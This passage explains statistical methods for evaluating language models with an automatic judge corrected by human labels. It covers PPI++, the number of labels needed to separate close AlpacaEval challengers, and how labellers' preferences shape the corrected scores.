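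An evaluator may gain more by using the judge only where it is reliable than by using it everywhere. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, find the region where predictions are informative and ignore predictions elsewhere. In one of their constructed examples, the predictions were informative in both halves of the data but in opposite directions, so PPI++ gained nothing. Using the predictions from only one half reduced the variance by up to 16%. A benchmark could rely on the judge for questions it can answer and on people for the rest, provided the evaluator applies the same rule to labelled and unlabelled prompts.

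Ordering closely matched challengers is expensive with all of these methods. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts from a judge like the one in the example, an evaluator would need about 22,000 human labels per challenger to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.09 points between two challengers, which is the median gap in AlpacaEval 2.0's top ten. Labelling both challengers' answers to the same prompts could lower this number, and having people compare the two challengers directly could lower it further.

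The corrected score also reflects the tastes of whoever provides the labels. If Arena's voters overvalue long answers, correcting the judge's score with a sample of their votes will move it towards that preference. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to people whose verdicts differ from the desired standard. An evaluator who cares about accuracy could therefore correct Arena's votes with a smaller sample of expert judgments.
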